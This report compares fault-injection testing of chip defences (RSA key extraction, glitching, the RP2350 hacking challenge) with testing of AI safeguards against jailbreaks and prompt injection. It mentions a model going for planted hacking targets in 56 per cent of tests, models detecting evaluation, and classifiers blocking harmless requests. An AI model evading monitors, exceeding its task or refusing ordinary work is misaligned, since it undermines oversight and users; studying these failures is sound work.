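# Testing AI safety measures the way chip defences are tested: fault injection as a model

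## What is being compared

Fault injection means deliberately disturbing a running chip, for example with a voltage dip, an electromagnetic pulse or a laser flash, so that it computes wrongly. An attacker can use the wrong result to extract a secret key or get past a security check. Chip makers therefore build in countermeasures, hardware or software features meant to prevent, tolerate or detect injected faults. Hardware security researchers test these countermeasures by disturbing real chips in a controlled way and recording whether each defence works as its designers claimed.

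Companies that offer large AI systems make similar claims. They add safeguards meant to stop harmful use or harmful behaviour, and they publish statements about how well the safeguards work. Should researchers test those statements in the same spirit as they test chip defences? Which of the conditions that make such testing work on chips are missing for AI? AI researchers who call for such testing usually appeal to computer security in general. The detailed comparison with fault injection is this report's own, and it has to be judged on the public evidence from the two fields.

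### How one error becomes an attack

Programmers assume that the hardware will execute their software correctly. *Fault Attacks on Secure Embedded Software* (Yuce, Schaumont and Witteman, 2020) describes the fault attacker as someone who breaks that assumption. The attacker typically cannot open up the program or read the chip's internals, but can push the chip outside its normal operating conditions, observe the output, and work backwards from it.

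*On the Importance of Eliminating Errors in Cryptographic Computations* (Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton, 2001) gives the full account of a 1997 result that showed how much a single wrong output can reveal. Its main example is RSA, a widely used scheme for digital signatures. An RSA key includes a public number N, the product of two large secret primes p and q, and anyone who can split N into p and q can forge signatures. To sign a message x, a device computes S = x^d mod N, the remainder on dividing x^d by N, where d is a secret exponent. Most devices compute the signature once modulo p and once modulo q, then combine the two results with the Chinese remainder theorem, which makes signing about four times as fast.

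Now suppose an error spoils the half modulo p and leaves the other half intact. The faulty signature Ŝ agrees with the correct one modulo q but not modulo p. The difference S − Ŝ is then a multiple of q and not of p, and so

gcd(S − Ŝ, N) = q.

Computers find greatest common divisors quickly even for enormous numbers, so an attacker can recover the secret factor at once. In a small example, N = 55 = 5 × 11, the correct signature is 17 and the faulty one is 28. Both leave a remainder of 6 when divided by 11, but they leave 2 and 3 when divided by 5. Their difference is 11, one of the two secret primes.

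The attack works with any kind and number of errors, as long as they stay in one half of the computation. The cryptographer Arjen Lenstra soon showed that an attacker who knows the message needs only the faulty signature, not a correct one as well. Attacks on other schemes need more faulty outputs. Boneh and colleagues estimated about 1,000 faulty signatures for RSA without the shortcut. For two protocols by which a device proves its identity, they estimated about 10 faulty runs for one and 10,000 for the other.

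They also stressed that all this was theory and that they knew of no published physical experiment. They thought that causing a useful fault in smartcards, most of which had tamper sensors, would probably cost more than it earned. That guess no longer holds up well. Breier and Hou (2022), in *How Practical Are Fault Injection Attacks, Really?*, surveyed the equipment and found that tools costing less than a thousand dollars are often enough for the most common processor types.

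The main methods are these:

- Voltage glitching briefly disturbs the chip's power supply, so that signals arrive late and the circuit stores wrong values.
- Clock glitching shortens a tick of the signal that paces the chip, with much the same effect, but only where that signal comes from outside.
- Overheating makes a chip err too, though the attacker has little control over where or when.
- An electromagnetic pulse from a small coil upsets one region of the chip, and the attacker can usually leave the package closed.
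- A laser can flip a single bit, but the attacker normally has to expose the silicon first.
- Rowhammer needs no equipment beyond a computer: a program reads the same rows of memory so often that bits in neighbouring rows change.

More expensive fault-injection equipment is more precise. *SoK* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) puts the cheapest voltage or clock set-up at about 50 dollars and a high-end laser bench at 50,000 dollars or more. In the experiments it cites, glitching succeeded 1.4 per cent of the time and lasers close to 100 per cent.

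Besides extracting keys, attackers can use fault injection to defeat the check that many devices make of the maker's signature on their software before starting it. That check depends on a few instructions. If a fault makes the processor skip a critical one, the device may start unapproved software as though the check had succeeded.

### Countermeasures and the fault model

The simplest remedy, recommended by Boneh and colleagues, is for the device to verify its result before releasing it. Many defences build on this idea by having the device perform a sensitive step twice, or on two circuits side by side, and stop if the results differ. *Hardware Designer's Guide to Fault Attacks*, by Karaklajić, Schmidt and Verbauwhede, puts the overhead of plain duplication at 100 per cent or more, which is why designers look for checks with less overhead that exploit some property of the particular algorithm.

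Sensors respond to the disturbance itself. A chip may have light detectors, clock monitors, or a wire mesh that detects tampering, and it halts or resets when one of them is triggered. IOActive, a company that evaluates chip security, describes the glitch detectors in the RP2350, a microcontroller from 2024. Each detector compares two small storage cells that should agree, and the chip resets if a glitch upsets one of them. Designers also combine methods. *Security through Transparency* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) lists both a redundancy coprocessor and the glitch detector among the RP2350's security features.

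Random delays make a fault harder to time. A fault has to land on one particular operation, and attackers usually count forward from something they can observe, such as power-on. In *Software-Based Fault Injection Countermeasures (Part 2/3)*, Boone and Khan (2021) recommend waits of random length between any such event and a sensitive step. They acknowledge that the product starts more slowly and that a sophisticated attacker can measure the delay from the chip's current consumption or electromagnetic emissions.

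Each of these defences works only against certain errors. Comparing two runs helps only if the attacker cannot spoil both in the same way, and Breier and Hou cite an attack in which two lasers put an identical fault into both copies of a duplicated circuit. A light sensor does not detect a voltage dip. Designers therefore work from a fault model, a list of the errors they assume an attacker can cause. Typical entries are a flipped bit, a byte changed to a random value or a skipped instruction. A fuller model also specifies how precisely the attacker controls the place and time of the fault, how many bits change, and how long the change lasts. The fault model is part of a wider threat model, which covers who the attacker is, what they know and what they can do.

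A good fault model turns a defence into a claim that someone can refute. Boone and Khan offer code patterns that should keep an attacker out even if the processor skips or misreads any two instructions. They claim no protection against three, and they assume that a glitch cannot alter values already held in the processor's registers. One successful break with two skipped instructions would prove them wrong. But the model may not match the physical chip. Moro, Heydemann and colleagues (2014) say in *Experimental evaluation of two software countermeasures against fault attacks* that a countermeasure's practical value depends heavily on the accuracy of its fault model. Defences proved correct on paper have failed on real chips.

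According to Karaklajić and colleagues, no generic countermeasure prevents all attacks, and in practice designers aim only to make an attack too expensive. They are also at a disadvantage, because they must foresee every threat and an attacker needs only one success.

### Safeguards around an AI system

An AI model in public use also has several layers of protection. Developers train the model itself to refuse certain requests. They also add filters, usually classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check what users send or what the model produces and block what looks dangerous. Account checks allow different uses depending on who the user is. Developers also monitor for misuse across conversations or after the fact and, in newer systems, monitor the model's own conduct.

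OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the layers are used together. OpenAI published it in September, before releasing a model that it judged able to find and exploit unknown security flaws without a person guiding each step. The company combines trained refusals, classifiers and later detection of abuse, and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. Other classifiers check the model's reasoning and actions and stop activity that looks unauthorised, because a capable model could do damage with no malicious user involved.

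The two kinds of attack that matter most here are jailbreaks and prompt injection. A jailbreak is an input that a user writes to get a model to give help its safeguards should block. In prompt injection, someone else attacks the user by hiding instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to make the model act against the user's wishes.

Claims about safeguards appear mostly in system cards, the documents developers publish about a model's tests and risks, and in statements made under a company's safety framework, its policy for deciding when a model is safe enough to release. OpenAI wrote that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", a claim too broad for any single experiment to settle. The same document makes a narrower claim that is easier to test, which is that Astra refuses 91.5 per cent of requests in OpenAI's own set of cybersecurity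 jailbreak tests, against 59 per cent for the earlier GPT‑5.6 Sol.

That figure was measured on a sample of attacks, whereas a promise about any two skipped instructions covers every such fault. A new successful jailbreak would not contradict the figure, which covers only the attacks in the set and already includes an 8.5 per cent failure rate. The figure also doesn't measure how well Astra would resist an attacker who had studied its defences first. This is a practical concern because OpenAI says its automated testing found "universal jailbreaks" before the previous model's safeguards were improved, and published AI defences have also failed.

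Anthropic's account of the classifiers on its Claude Fable 5 model comes closer to a specification. It sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups. The classifiers should block all prohibited uses, such as ransomware, and, for now, high-risk work that professionals do legitimately, such as developing exploits. They should let through many low-risk requests and, in principle, all benign ones. In practice, Anthropic keeps a "safety margin", blocking some harmless requests to be surer of catching the harmful ones. These blocked harmless requests, which burden legitimate users, correspond to the overhead that a defence adds to a chip.

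A fault model sets out the methods of attack that a defence should withstand, but this list sets out the uses that the classifiers should stop. A fault model for AI would have to name the ways of disguising a request, languages, conversation lengths or numbers of attempts that the classifiers should withstand, and there is no agreed way of listing those.

Developers also report what they have not found. Anthropic writes in its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, "We have not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak". How much this shows depends on how hard people looked and how severe a jailbreak must be to count as "critical". In the part of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developers intend, OpenAI cautions that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

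### Two senses of fault injection

So far fault injection has meant attacking a defence. Engineers also use the term for making a component fail on purpose to see whether the rest of the system copes, and this use has older roots. *The Sorcerer's Apprentice Guide to Fault Attacks* (Bar-El, Choukri and colleagues, 2004) traces the study of faults to the 1970s, when people noticed that radioactive particles caused errors in chips and the aerospace industry grew concerned. A 1975 paper reported four such errors in 17 years of satellite operation. Engineers used lasers to test the reliability of microchips long before anyone used them to attack cryptography.

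Testing a chip against radiation and testing it against attackers may use the same equipment, but the reasoning is different. Radiation strikes at random, so a satellite builder wants to know how often errors occur and whether the system recovers. An attacker picks the worst moment and tries again after each failure, so an error rate that is acceptable in orbit can be high enough for a thief to defeat a smartcard's security.

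For an AI system, fault injection in the reliability sense would mean, for example, switching off an output filter to see whether monitoring still catches the harm. One of OpenAI's tests comes close to this. The company gave models very hard or impossible hacking tasks, planted tempting targets in the surrounding infrastructure, and kept its cyber safeguards from intervening. GPT‑5.6 Sol went for the planted targets in 56 per cent of the tests that simulated the benchmark environment, and Astra in none. Because the safeguards could not intervene, the result reflects only the models' training. It does not measure how hard the safeguards would be for an attacker to defeat, which is what fault injection tests in the sense that matters for this comparison.

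*Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (2026) also connects the two fields, but it concerns physical faults in small devices that run neural networks, so the attacker still disturbs the chip. The comparison with AI safeguards is about method and does not require physical interference with hardware.

### The parts of the comparison

A test of a defence has seven parts, and chips and AI systems can differ on each of them.

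The *claim* is what the defence should stop and under what assumptions. The *specimen* is the object under test. A researcher can buy a chip and keep it on the bench, but most leading AI models run on the developer's computers, where the developer can change them. Tests also differ in access. White-box access means testing with full knowledge of a system's internals, and black-box access means testing only through its inputs and outputs.

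The *disturbance* is a physical pulse in chip testing and usually a piece of text in AI safety testing. In both fields, a tester can replay a fixed list of old attacks or build an adaptive attack, which is designed to defeat the particular defence being tested.

The *verdict* is the decision whether the defence held. If an attacker extracts a chip's key, the defence has plainly failed. With an AI system, somebody has to judge whether an answer was really harmful. Testers then usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts or test cases in which the defence fails. Unlike a chip, a model may also detect that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and behave differently as a result.

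*Cost* is what the attacker needed to achieve the break. Chip evaluators express it as attack potential, a score for the time, skill, knowledge, access and equipment that an attack needs. For AI, Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks that includes how hard a jailbreak is to discover, how much effort it takes to turn it into a working attack, and how much harm it makes possible.

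*Repair* is what the maker can do once a break is known. A flaw in the silicon stays in every chip already sold. An AI developer can retrain a model or adjust a filter for all users of its service at once, though the change may create new weaknesses. *Publication* covers what testers disclose, to whom and when. A detailed report on a chip may help attackers, but they still have to obtain the device and the equipment. A working jailbreak is often text that anyone who reads it can try.

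## How a chip defence is tested, and why paper guarantees fail

Designers can support a chip defence with a mathematical proof, a simulation or an experiment on a physical chip. Proofs and simulations can cover every fault in the fault model, which is the designer's list of possible faults, but they give no evidence about faults outside it. Experiments are slow and cover far fewer cases, but the faults come from the chip itself rather than from the designer's list.

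Moro and colleagues tested two defences on the same microcontroller. Most of the team had designed the first and formally proved it correct. Alessandro Barenghi and colleagues had published the second in 2010. Moro's team knew of no earlier published experiment on defences of this type, so the second had apparently gone four years without a public test on real hardware.

### Two claims on one bench

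Both defences are changes to software. They replace a sensitive machine instruction with a short sequence that does the same job with some redundancy.

The first defence is meant to keep the program running correctly. Its designers claim that the sequence still gives the right result if the processor skips any one instruction in it. Often, writing an instruction twice is enough, because repeating it changes nothing. Subroutine calls are harder to protect, because two calls would run the subroutine twice. For these, the sequence calculates the return address twice and then includes two jumps to the subroutine. The return address is after both jumps, so the subroutine runs only once. The method covers almost all of the processor's instructions but does not protect data. If a pulse changes a number being loaded from memory, the program continues with the wrong number.

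The second defence is meant to detect errors by applying the usual repetition check to single instructions. It runs an instruction twice, keeps the two results in different registers (the processor's small internal stores), and jumps to an error routine if they differ. Barenghi and colleagues intended this to detect any single fault, including corrupted data and some cases in which one instruction turns into another. This is a broader claim about faults, but it applies to fewer instructions, because the method cannot yet protect branches, which send the program to a different place, or instructions that use the processor's status flags.

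The bench had a pulse generator, a coil half a millimetre across, a motorised table for the chip and a computer to control them. The team found a good position for the coil by trial and error and kept it there, then varied only the timing and strength of the pulse. The computer restarted the microcontroller before each pulse so that every try began from the same state. Each try took about one second.

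The first sweep involved no defence. Its purpose was to find out what kinds of fault the bench could cause in a single instruction, which loaded a distinctive number from memory into a register. The team used nine pulse strengths. They moved the pulse through a window of 200 nanoseconds in steps of 0.2 nanoseconds, which makes 1,000 different moments, and they tried each combination twice:

9 × 1,000 × 2 = 18,000 tries.

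At one second each, that is 18,000 seconds, or five hours, for one instruction and one coil position. Ten coil positions would have taken more than two days. No tester can cover everything an attacker might try, even on a small chip with a fully automatic bench.

The same equipment, aimed at the same instruction, caused two different kinds of fault, and the first defence addressed only one of them. Earlier pulses hit the processor while it was fetching the instruction. Most of these made the instruction meaningless, and the chip reported an error. Later pulses hit the number as it came from memory and produced many different wrong values.

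According to *InjectV* (2026), which describes a simulator for fault attacks, most faults either have no visible effect or cause a harmless crash. A tester therefore needs a way to score the few that an attacker can use. Scoring by the percentage of tries that give a wrong result can make a defence look better merely because the protected program is longer. Suppose an unprotected instruction is vulnerable at 50 of 500 moments, and its protected version at 100 of 2,000. The percentage has halved, from 10 to 5, but the attacker now has twice as many moments to aim at. Moro and colleagues instead counted wrong results, so by their measure a defence works only if the count falls even though the protected version takes longer to run.

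### Results on simple code and on an operating system

The team tried the first defence on a subroutine call, using 16 pulse strengths and, for the protected version, a window of 400 nanoseconds. One pass over those settings takes 32,000 tries, or almost nine hours. In its default form, the defence seemed to give no real protection.

This happened because the processor fetches 32 bits of its program at a time, but many of its instructions are only 16 bits long, so one fetch can bring in two of them. In the test, the two copies of a duplicated instruction happened to arrive in the same fetch, and a single pulse could apparently corrupt both. The proof did not cover this case because it dealt only with a single skipped instruction.

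The team fixed this by forcing the software to use the 32-bit form of each instruction, so that each fetch brought in only one. Very few wrong results remained, but some of this improvement probably did not come from duplication. Almost every 16-bit pattern encodes a valid instruction, so a few flipped bits can turn one instruction into another. Most 32-bit patterns are invalid, and the processor raises an error when it encounters one. Even a single unprotected call in 32-bit form gave no wrong results under negative pulses, although positive pulses could still disturb it.

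The second defence had the same weakness. With short instructions and negative pulses, a protected load was vulnerable at more moments than an unprotected one. The defence worked well against positive pulses, and with long instructions it worked against both kinds.

Moro and colleagues then tested more realistic code from FreeRTOS, an open-source operating system for small devices. One routine removes the processor's special privileges before an ordinary task starts. If a fault skips the instruction that does this, the task keeps privileges it should not have. The team applied the first defence to every instruction in the routine, with each instruction in its long form. The defence worked well only against positive pulses.

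The researchers suspected that the fault model was the problem. When an instruction seems to have been skipped, the fault has often changed it into another instruction that has no noticeable effect. In simple code the difference may not matter, but in a longer routine the changed instruction can do damage. Nobody had found a mistake in the proof that the sequence still works when one instruction is skipped, but it covered only that fault, and the pulses were also causing others.

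The second defence, with its broader fault model, did better. The team tested it on 14 instructions that set up a new task, including its priority. Protecting only the three instructions that load data helped moderately, while protecting all 14 left fewer than 20 wrong outputs at each pulse strength.

These results come from one microcontroller, one coil position and one way of causing faults. The team argued that electromagnetic pulses cause much the same faults as glitches or lasers and so make a fair test. Even if that is right, the figures would differ on another chip. The narrower finding, that a correct proof did not predict how the defence would behave on this chip, does carry over.

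### Faults that the model left out

The proved defence failed again two years later, on a different kind of processor. Most processors use a pipeline, carrying out one instruction while decoding the next and fetching the one after that. A brief disturbance can therefore affect several instructions at once, each at a different stage.

Yuce, Ghalaty and colleagues (2016), in *Software Fault Resistance is Futile*, used this overlap to break several published defences with one well-placed fault each. Patrick Schaumont, a member of the team, gives an example in a short summary with the same title. A program reads a value from memory twice, compares the two copies and stops if they differ. An attacker can defeat this without putting the same error into both copies, because the comparison enters the pipeline before the first read has finished. A single glitch can spoil the first copy and also turn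 the comparison into an instruction that does nothing, so the program never detects that the copies differ. According to Schaumont, the pipeline analysis this requires is "not very difficult for an adversary".

*Analyzing the Fault Injection Sensitivity of Secure Embedded Software*, the longer account by Yuce, Ghalaty and colleagues, names three types of defence that failed: duplicated instructions, parity checks (which look for changed bits) and fault-tolerant sequences. Yuce and colleagues blame fault models that describe errors in circuits but not their effects on running software. Knowledge of the pipeline also cut the number of faults needed to attack an unprotected encryption program to about a tenth of what blind attempts required.

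Other defences rest on an assumption about how many faults an attacker can cause in one run. NXP, a chip maker, protects some security settings in its microcontrollers by storing each one in two separate registers. If a fault stops the program from writing to one register, the hardware detects the mismatch. To get past this, an attacker has to disturb both writes in the same run, which designers had generally thought too difficult with voltage glitches.

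In *Oops..! I Glitched It Again!*, Saß, Mitev and Sadeghi (2023) built a device that could deliver several precisely timed glitches after a single starting signal. They tested it on four microcontrollers that divide their software into a secure and a non-secure part. All four had security checks that depended on one another, and the two NXP chips also had the duplicate registers. The team defeated the protection on all four, so non-secure software could read the secure memory.

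The hardest attack needed four successful faults in one run. The first fault alone succeeded in about 45 per cent of tries, and all four together succeeded about three times in a million. The bench could make a million tries in a day and a half, so the attack succeeded about once every twelve hours. NXP acknowledged the findings and began working with the researchers on a patch. The researchers proposed a random delay before each protected write as a possible remedy. If each of two delays can take any of ten lengths, the chance of hitting both writes falls by a factor of 10 × 10 = 100.

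The duplicate registers may still detect a single fault, as NXP's engineers designed them to, but the assumption that nobody would manage several faults was wrong. Such an assumption can be reasonable when a chip is designed and wrong a few years later, once somebody has built better equipment.

Karim Abdellatif and Olivier Hériveaux of Ledger, which makes hardware wallets for cryptocurrency, encountered the same distinction without knowing what defences they faced. They tested the DS28C36, an Analog Devices security chip used in another company's wallet. Analog Devices promised several layers of protection against physical attack, but its short public data sheet did not say how many faults the chip should withstand. *DeepCover DS28C36* describes how they stored data in the chip's memory, locked it against reading and then tried to read it while firing a laser at one spot after another.

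The researchers first scanned the whole chip with single laser pulses for several weeks. They saw only five kinds of response, and none contained the locked data. The closest was the content of a different page, a public key that anyone may read. They then measured the chip's power consumption 100,000 times with a page unlocked and 100,000 times with it locked. A statistical comparison suggested that the chip handled the lock setting at two separate moments. Once the researchers had found the right spot, one laser pulse at each moment released the locked data in 99 per cent of tries.

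The attack worked on all 16 pages meant for users' own data. It did not work on the pages that hold private keys, where the chip returned a fixed value that the researchers could not identify. The attack alone also did not open the wallet, because the wallet's maker had spread the secret over three chips, all of which an attacker would have to break. The researchers told both companies before publishing. The double pulses broke a protection that users relied on, but it is hard to say which promise this violated, because the data sheet contained none about the number of faults.

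Specialists in the theory recognise the problem. Richter-Brockmann, Sasdrich and Güneysu (2022) observe in *Revisiting Fault Adversary Models* that researchers mostly check their defences against attacker models they devised themselves, and that these models are often only loosely tied to what happens physically. Toprakhisar, Nikova and Nikov (2024) likewise argue that designers protect against the assumptions behind particular published attacks, which cover only part of what fault injection can do. Liu and colleagues add that hardware specialists study how faults arise and software specialists study how attackers exploit them, but few models connect the two.

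The most widely used theoretical model gives the attacker a fixed maximum number of faults. In their slides for *The Random Fault Model* (2023), Dhooghe and Nikova describe this as "Not how real attacks work". In their own model, an attacker can target any part of a circuit, but each fault has only a limited chance of success. This is closer to what Saß and colleagues saw in their experiments, where the fourth fault was possible but rare. With this model, a designer estimates how often an attack will succeed instead of guaranteeing that it is impossible.

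Fault models can also overstate what an attacker can do. In *Glitching Demystified* (2021), Spensky, Machiry and colleagues write that many researchers believed a glitch could change code or memory more or less at will, because published papers had demonstrated such effects. Those demonstrations depended on well-understood laboratory systems that somebody had already tuned, and Spensky and colleagues consider such attacks practically impossible outside the laboratory.

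Researchers compared a software emulation of a common processor with the physical chip. In the emulation, changing ones to zeros in a branch instruction made the processor skip it more than 60 per cent of the time. In the hardware test, they glitched the clock of a chip running an endless loop that only a fault could end. They made about 78,000 attempts on each of three versions of the loop, and fewer than 1 per cent succeeded.

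The two rates measure different things. The emulator always changed bits in the chosen instruction, whereas many real glitches did nothing useful. The low figure is also an average over good and bad settings. An automatic search found settings that worked ten times out of ten, in the best case within 16 minutes, so the average understates what a patient attacker can achieve.

The same experiments also measured how much a second check helps. When the team placed two identical loops in a row, so that an attacker had to glitch both, the success rate fell by a factor of between 1.6 and 6. That is less protection than one might expect, although the attacker had ideal conditions, with an exact timing signal for each glitch. A single long glitch covering both checks sometimes worked even better, raising the success rate for one of the loops from 0.07 to 0.73 per cent.

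### Mistakes in carrying out the design

Some defences fail even though their fault model is adequate, because the finished product does not contain what the designer intended. Moro and colleagues partly attribute the short-instruction problem to this mismatch. On this chip, their defence needed one instruction per fetch, so a programmer who let the standard tools choose the instruction length would have lost most of the protection without noticing.

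Compilers, the programs that turn source code into machine instructions, can also remove a defence. They delete code that has no effect, and a second check of the same condition has no effect in normal operation, so a programmer can write the check and ship a product without it. Spensky and colleagues therefore built a tool, GlitchResistor, that adds most of its defences during compilation and marks them so that later steps don't remove them. The tool repeats important checks in an altered form, replaces simple values such as 0 and 1 with values that differ in many bits, and inserts random delays.

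They tested it against the attacks that had worked before. The endless loop, which had been easiest to break, was the harder case to defend. With all the defences on, 10 of 107,811 single glitches still got out of it. The authors write that the tool stopped every single-glitch attack they tried, but their own results table contradicts this. Long glitches succeeded 258 times in 98,010 tries (about 0.26 per cent). The tool did better on an ordinary yes-or-no check of the kind that guards most real code, where none of 107,811 single glitches and only 3 of 98,010 long ones succeeded.

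The authors had foreseen how a single glitch might get through. They had marked the variable in the loop as one that could change at any moment, so the tool could not safely read it twice. If a glitch corrupted the only reading, both checks used the same wrong value and passed.

These are good results for a software-only defence, and the overhead was moderate. Without random delays, the defence made the test device take about 20 per cent longer to start and increased the size of its program by 15 per cent. With delays everywhere, starting took almost four times as long, excluding a fixed set-up time, so the authors suggest using delays only where they matter most. They also tested the defence under conditions that were unusually favourable to an attacker, including control of the chip's clock. But they chose the attacks on their own tool, and an outside team might have thought of others.

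### Unprotected surroundings

A defence can also work well while something next to it fails. In the FreeRTOS priority test, for example, Moro and colleagues protected only the instructions that loaded data, and the remaining errors came from the unprotected instructions around them.

With RS-Mask, the weak part belonged to the defence itself. RS-Mask is a 2020 design for protecting AES, the most widely used encryption standard, against attackers who cause many faults and note which ones leave the output unchanged. If a fault's effect depends on the secret data, even an unchanged output reveals something about that data. RS-Mask therefore mixes random numbers into the calculation so that the values inside the circuit look equally random whatever the secret is. Its designers proved that the mixing has this property.

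Toprakhisar, Nikova and Nikov found in *Picking up the Fallen Mask* (2025) that the proof covered the mixing but not the extra circuitry that performs it. One step of AES replaces each byte with its inverse, the equivalent of turning x into 1/x. Zero has no inverse, so RS-Mask has additional circuitry to handle it. A fault in some parts of this circuitry affects the output only if the byte is zero, and a fault in other parts only if it is not. An attacker can therefore learn something about a secret byte by comparing outputs.

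They also found a weakness in the error check. RS-Mask calculates the result twice and scrambles the output if the two results disagree. But both calculations start from the same input, so a fault that changes the input corrupts both results in the same way. They still agree, and the check passes.

The researchers identified four groups of places where a single fault gives an attacker useful information. The original designers had examined only one fault location. The researchers' analysis on paper shows that the guarantee had gaps, but they did not inject faults into a physical chip, so it does not show how easily an attacker could hit those places with a laser.

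Toprakhisar and colleagues also designed a replacement that treats zero like any other value. It needs about 2.85 times the area of a circuit protected only against eavesdropping on power consumption and similar signals. They tested its resistance to that eavesdropping on real hardware, but they tested its response to faults in a software simulation, with 500,000 runs for each possible input. In the simulation, the chance of detecting a fault did not depend on the secret, as they had hoped, so the design has passed the kind of fault test that comes before a physical one. They warn that any circuit added for protection, including the simpler repairs they suggest for RS-Mask itself, also gives attackers a new target.

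### How often do tests overturn a claim?

These cases show that a test can overturn a careful claim, even one backed by a correct proof. They do not show that this happens often, because they are well-known or instructive examples rather than a random sample of all the defences that researchers have tested. Some of the defences also held up rather well, including the long form of the error-detecting sequence, most of GlitchResistor and the private-key pages of the DS28C36.

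Calculating how often defences fail requires a list of tested defences that includes those that survived. No such list has turned up. Breier and Hou did not try to provide one. They chose papers that described their equipment well enough to compare costs, and they state that their review is not comprehensive.

*Physical Fault Injection and Side-Channel Attacks on Mobile Devices* (Shepherd, Markantonakis and colleagues, 2021) is the broadest relevant survey, covering more than 50 papers from 2009 to 2021, some on fault injection and others on extracting secrets from signals such as power consumption. Shepherd and colleagues complain that recent research still concentrated on unprotected reference implementations, which are simple versions of a program without the defences a commercial product might have. They do not say what share of the papers did this. Breaking an unprotected program cannot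 disprove a claim about a defence, so a long list of successful fault attacks is weak evidence that defences fail.

Shepherd and colleagues also found that more than 80 per cent of the fault-injection papers tested only one target, and they warn that the reported success rates may be much too high for other devices. In research on eavesdropping attacks, a machine-learning method with a reported accuracy of 96 per cent dropped to 2.45 per cent on another board with the same chip. Shepherd and colleagues knew of no published attack on some of the best-protected parts of modern phones, such as Apple's Secure Enclave, but they point out that the absence of a known attack does not show that a chip is secure. These parts may be strong, or it may be that few people have tried to attack them and the makers reveal too little to help those who do.

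Publication bias probably distorts the picture further, because a broken defence makes a better paper than a month of failed pulses. Suppose researchers test 100 defences and break 10. If they publish all 10 successful attacks but only 9 of the 90 failures, the published record will suggest that more than half of the defences fail, when the true rate is 10 per cent. Nobody seems to have measured this effect for chip defences, so these figures only illustrate how strong it could be. The DS28C36 paper, for example, reports several weeks of unsuccessful single-pulse attacks before describing a successful double-pulse attack. It might not have been published if the double pulses had failed too.

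Bias in the opposite direction is also possible, because a company that finds a flaw before release can repair it quietly and keep the failure out of the public record. Laboratories that certify smartcards also use these attacks routinely, and a complete count would include their results.

To measure how often chip defences fail, researchers would have to choose the defences before knowing the outcome, test them with comparable effort and report every result. Until somebody does that, saying that they fail "often" is a guess. The evidence supports the more modest premise that people cannot tell from a proof or a data sheet which defences will fail on a real chip, and that experiments have exposed failures the designers had not foreseen.

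## The RP2350 challenges

Raspberry Pi, the British maker of small, cheap computers, ran a public test of this kind on one of its own chips. In August 2024 it released the RP2350, a microcontroller that sells for about a dollar, and offered money to anyone who could read a secret stored inside it. The company announced the target, the goal and the closing date in advance, so the public would have learned the result even if nobody had broken the chip.

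The chip was a good subject because its designers had expected fault attacks. The abstract of *Of Boot Vectors and Double Glitches*, a talk by some of the researchers who broke the RP2350, describes it as one of the first generally available microcontrollers with active defences against such attacks.

### What the chip was meant to withstand

In *Can you hack our new chip?*, Raspberry Pi first described the RP2350 informally as "pretty safe and sturdy" and admitted that anything can be hacked with enough time and resources. No experiment could refute that, but the company made more definite promises about the chip's individual features and later explained those promises in *Understanding RP2350's security features* (2025).

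The RP2350's main security feature is secure boot. Each time the chip starts, a small built-in program called the boot ROM checks that the software is signed with the chip owner's key. This check relies on information in one-time-programmable memory, where a bit can change from 0 to 1 but never back. The same memory holds the chip's security settings, including one that permanently disables debugging, the use of an outside tool that can stop the processor and read its memory. Owners can also store secrets there and lock them against software they don't trust.

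Four glitch detectors spread over the silicon and a redundancy coprocessor also protect all this against faults. The coprocessor is a small circuit attached to the main processors. Programmers add its instructions to sensitive code to check that the steps run in the right order, that none is missing and that important values are valid. If a check fails, the coprocessor halts everything. It can also delay each of its instructions by a random time of up to 127 clock cycles.

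### One secret and a clear verdict

Before the launch, Raspberry Pi asked two well-known hardware hackers, Thomas Roth and Colin O'Flynn, to test the chip. It then designed a public challenge with Roth's company, Hextree. The goal, according to *RP2350 Hacking Challenge* (2024), was to extract a 128-bit secret from a chip with secure boot on, debugging off and the glitch detectors running.

The company published the software that puts a chip into this state, so entrants could practise on their own. One version printed messages about what the chip was doing and showed how the secret is normally read. The version for the real test left out the messages because the code that prints them might have given attackers an extra target. Hextree built a board that gave easy access to the chip's power and clock lines, and 30,000 visitors to DEF CON, a large hacker conference, received a badge containing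 the chip.

Anyone who thought they had a working attack could write to Raspberry Pi, which would send them a fresh board with a new secret in it, and whoever read that secret won. A 128-bit secret has 2^128 possible values, or about 3.4 × 10^38, so nobody could win by a lucky guess. Nobody had to judge how serious the failure was, and an entrant could not win with an attack that worked only on a practice chip whose secret they already knew. The rules in *RP2350 Hacking Challenge at DEF CON 2024* provided a panel of three judges for disputes and gave the deciding vote to an independent judge.

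Raspberry Pi first offered $10,000 for breaking the RP2350 within about a month. Nobody claimed the prize. In September, Raspberry Pi doubled it to $20,000 and extended the deadline to the end of the year (*30,000 badges and still no hack?*).

That first month without a winner was weak evidence that the chip was secure. A reader in the United States commented that he had been unable to buy a board until the week before, and that he had not wanted to make the challenge's irreversible changes to his conference badge. Marius Muench of the University of Birmingham, one of the eventual winners, needed several months and ran into many dead ends. If Raspberry Pi had kept to its original deadline, it could truthfully have advertised that the chip had survived a public challenge.

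### Five breaks and five assumptions

In January 2025 Raspberry Pi announced that it had received four valid entries. Hextree, which Raspberry Pi had commissioned separately to evaluate the chip, had found a fifth break. The rules promised only one prize, but Raspberry Pi paid all four winners in full, $80,000 in total.

Aedan Cullen attacked the moment when the chip reads its security settings. As a safeguard, the chip also reads a known value, on the assumption that a power failure would corrupt it and reveal the tampering. But the memory could keep returning the known value after the power dropped, and reading that value in place of the real settings turned debugging back on. Although Raspberry Pi was willing to have the chip tested, it had bought the design of this memory from another company, and Cullen had to learn about it from images of the silicon, data sheets and patents, according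 to Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025).

Muench glitched the supply voltage during a restart command. Raspberry Pi had hardened the code that receives the command, but the function that carries it out relied on its inputs already being safe. The glitch detectors did not prevent the attack. As Muench and colleagues explain in their slides, the detectors suit the chip's normal 150 MHz clock, but this part of the software runs on a slower one.

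Kévin Courdesses attacked the RP2350 with a laser, which does not disturb the supply voltage in the way the chip's detectors are meant to register. The signature check was effective only if the data it verified was the software that would run next, and one fault could make the two differ. *Laser Fault Injection on a Budget* (2025) describes the equipment, which Courdesses built himself.

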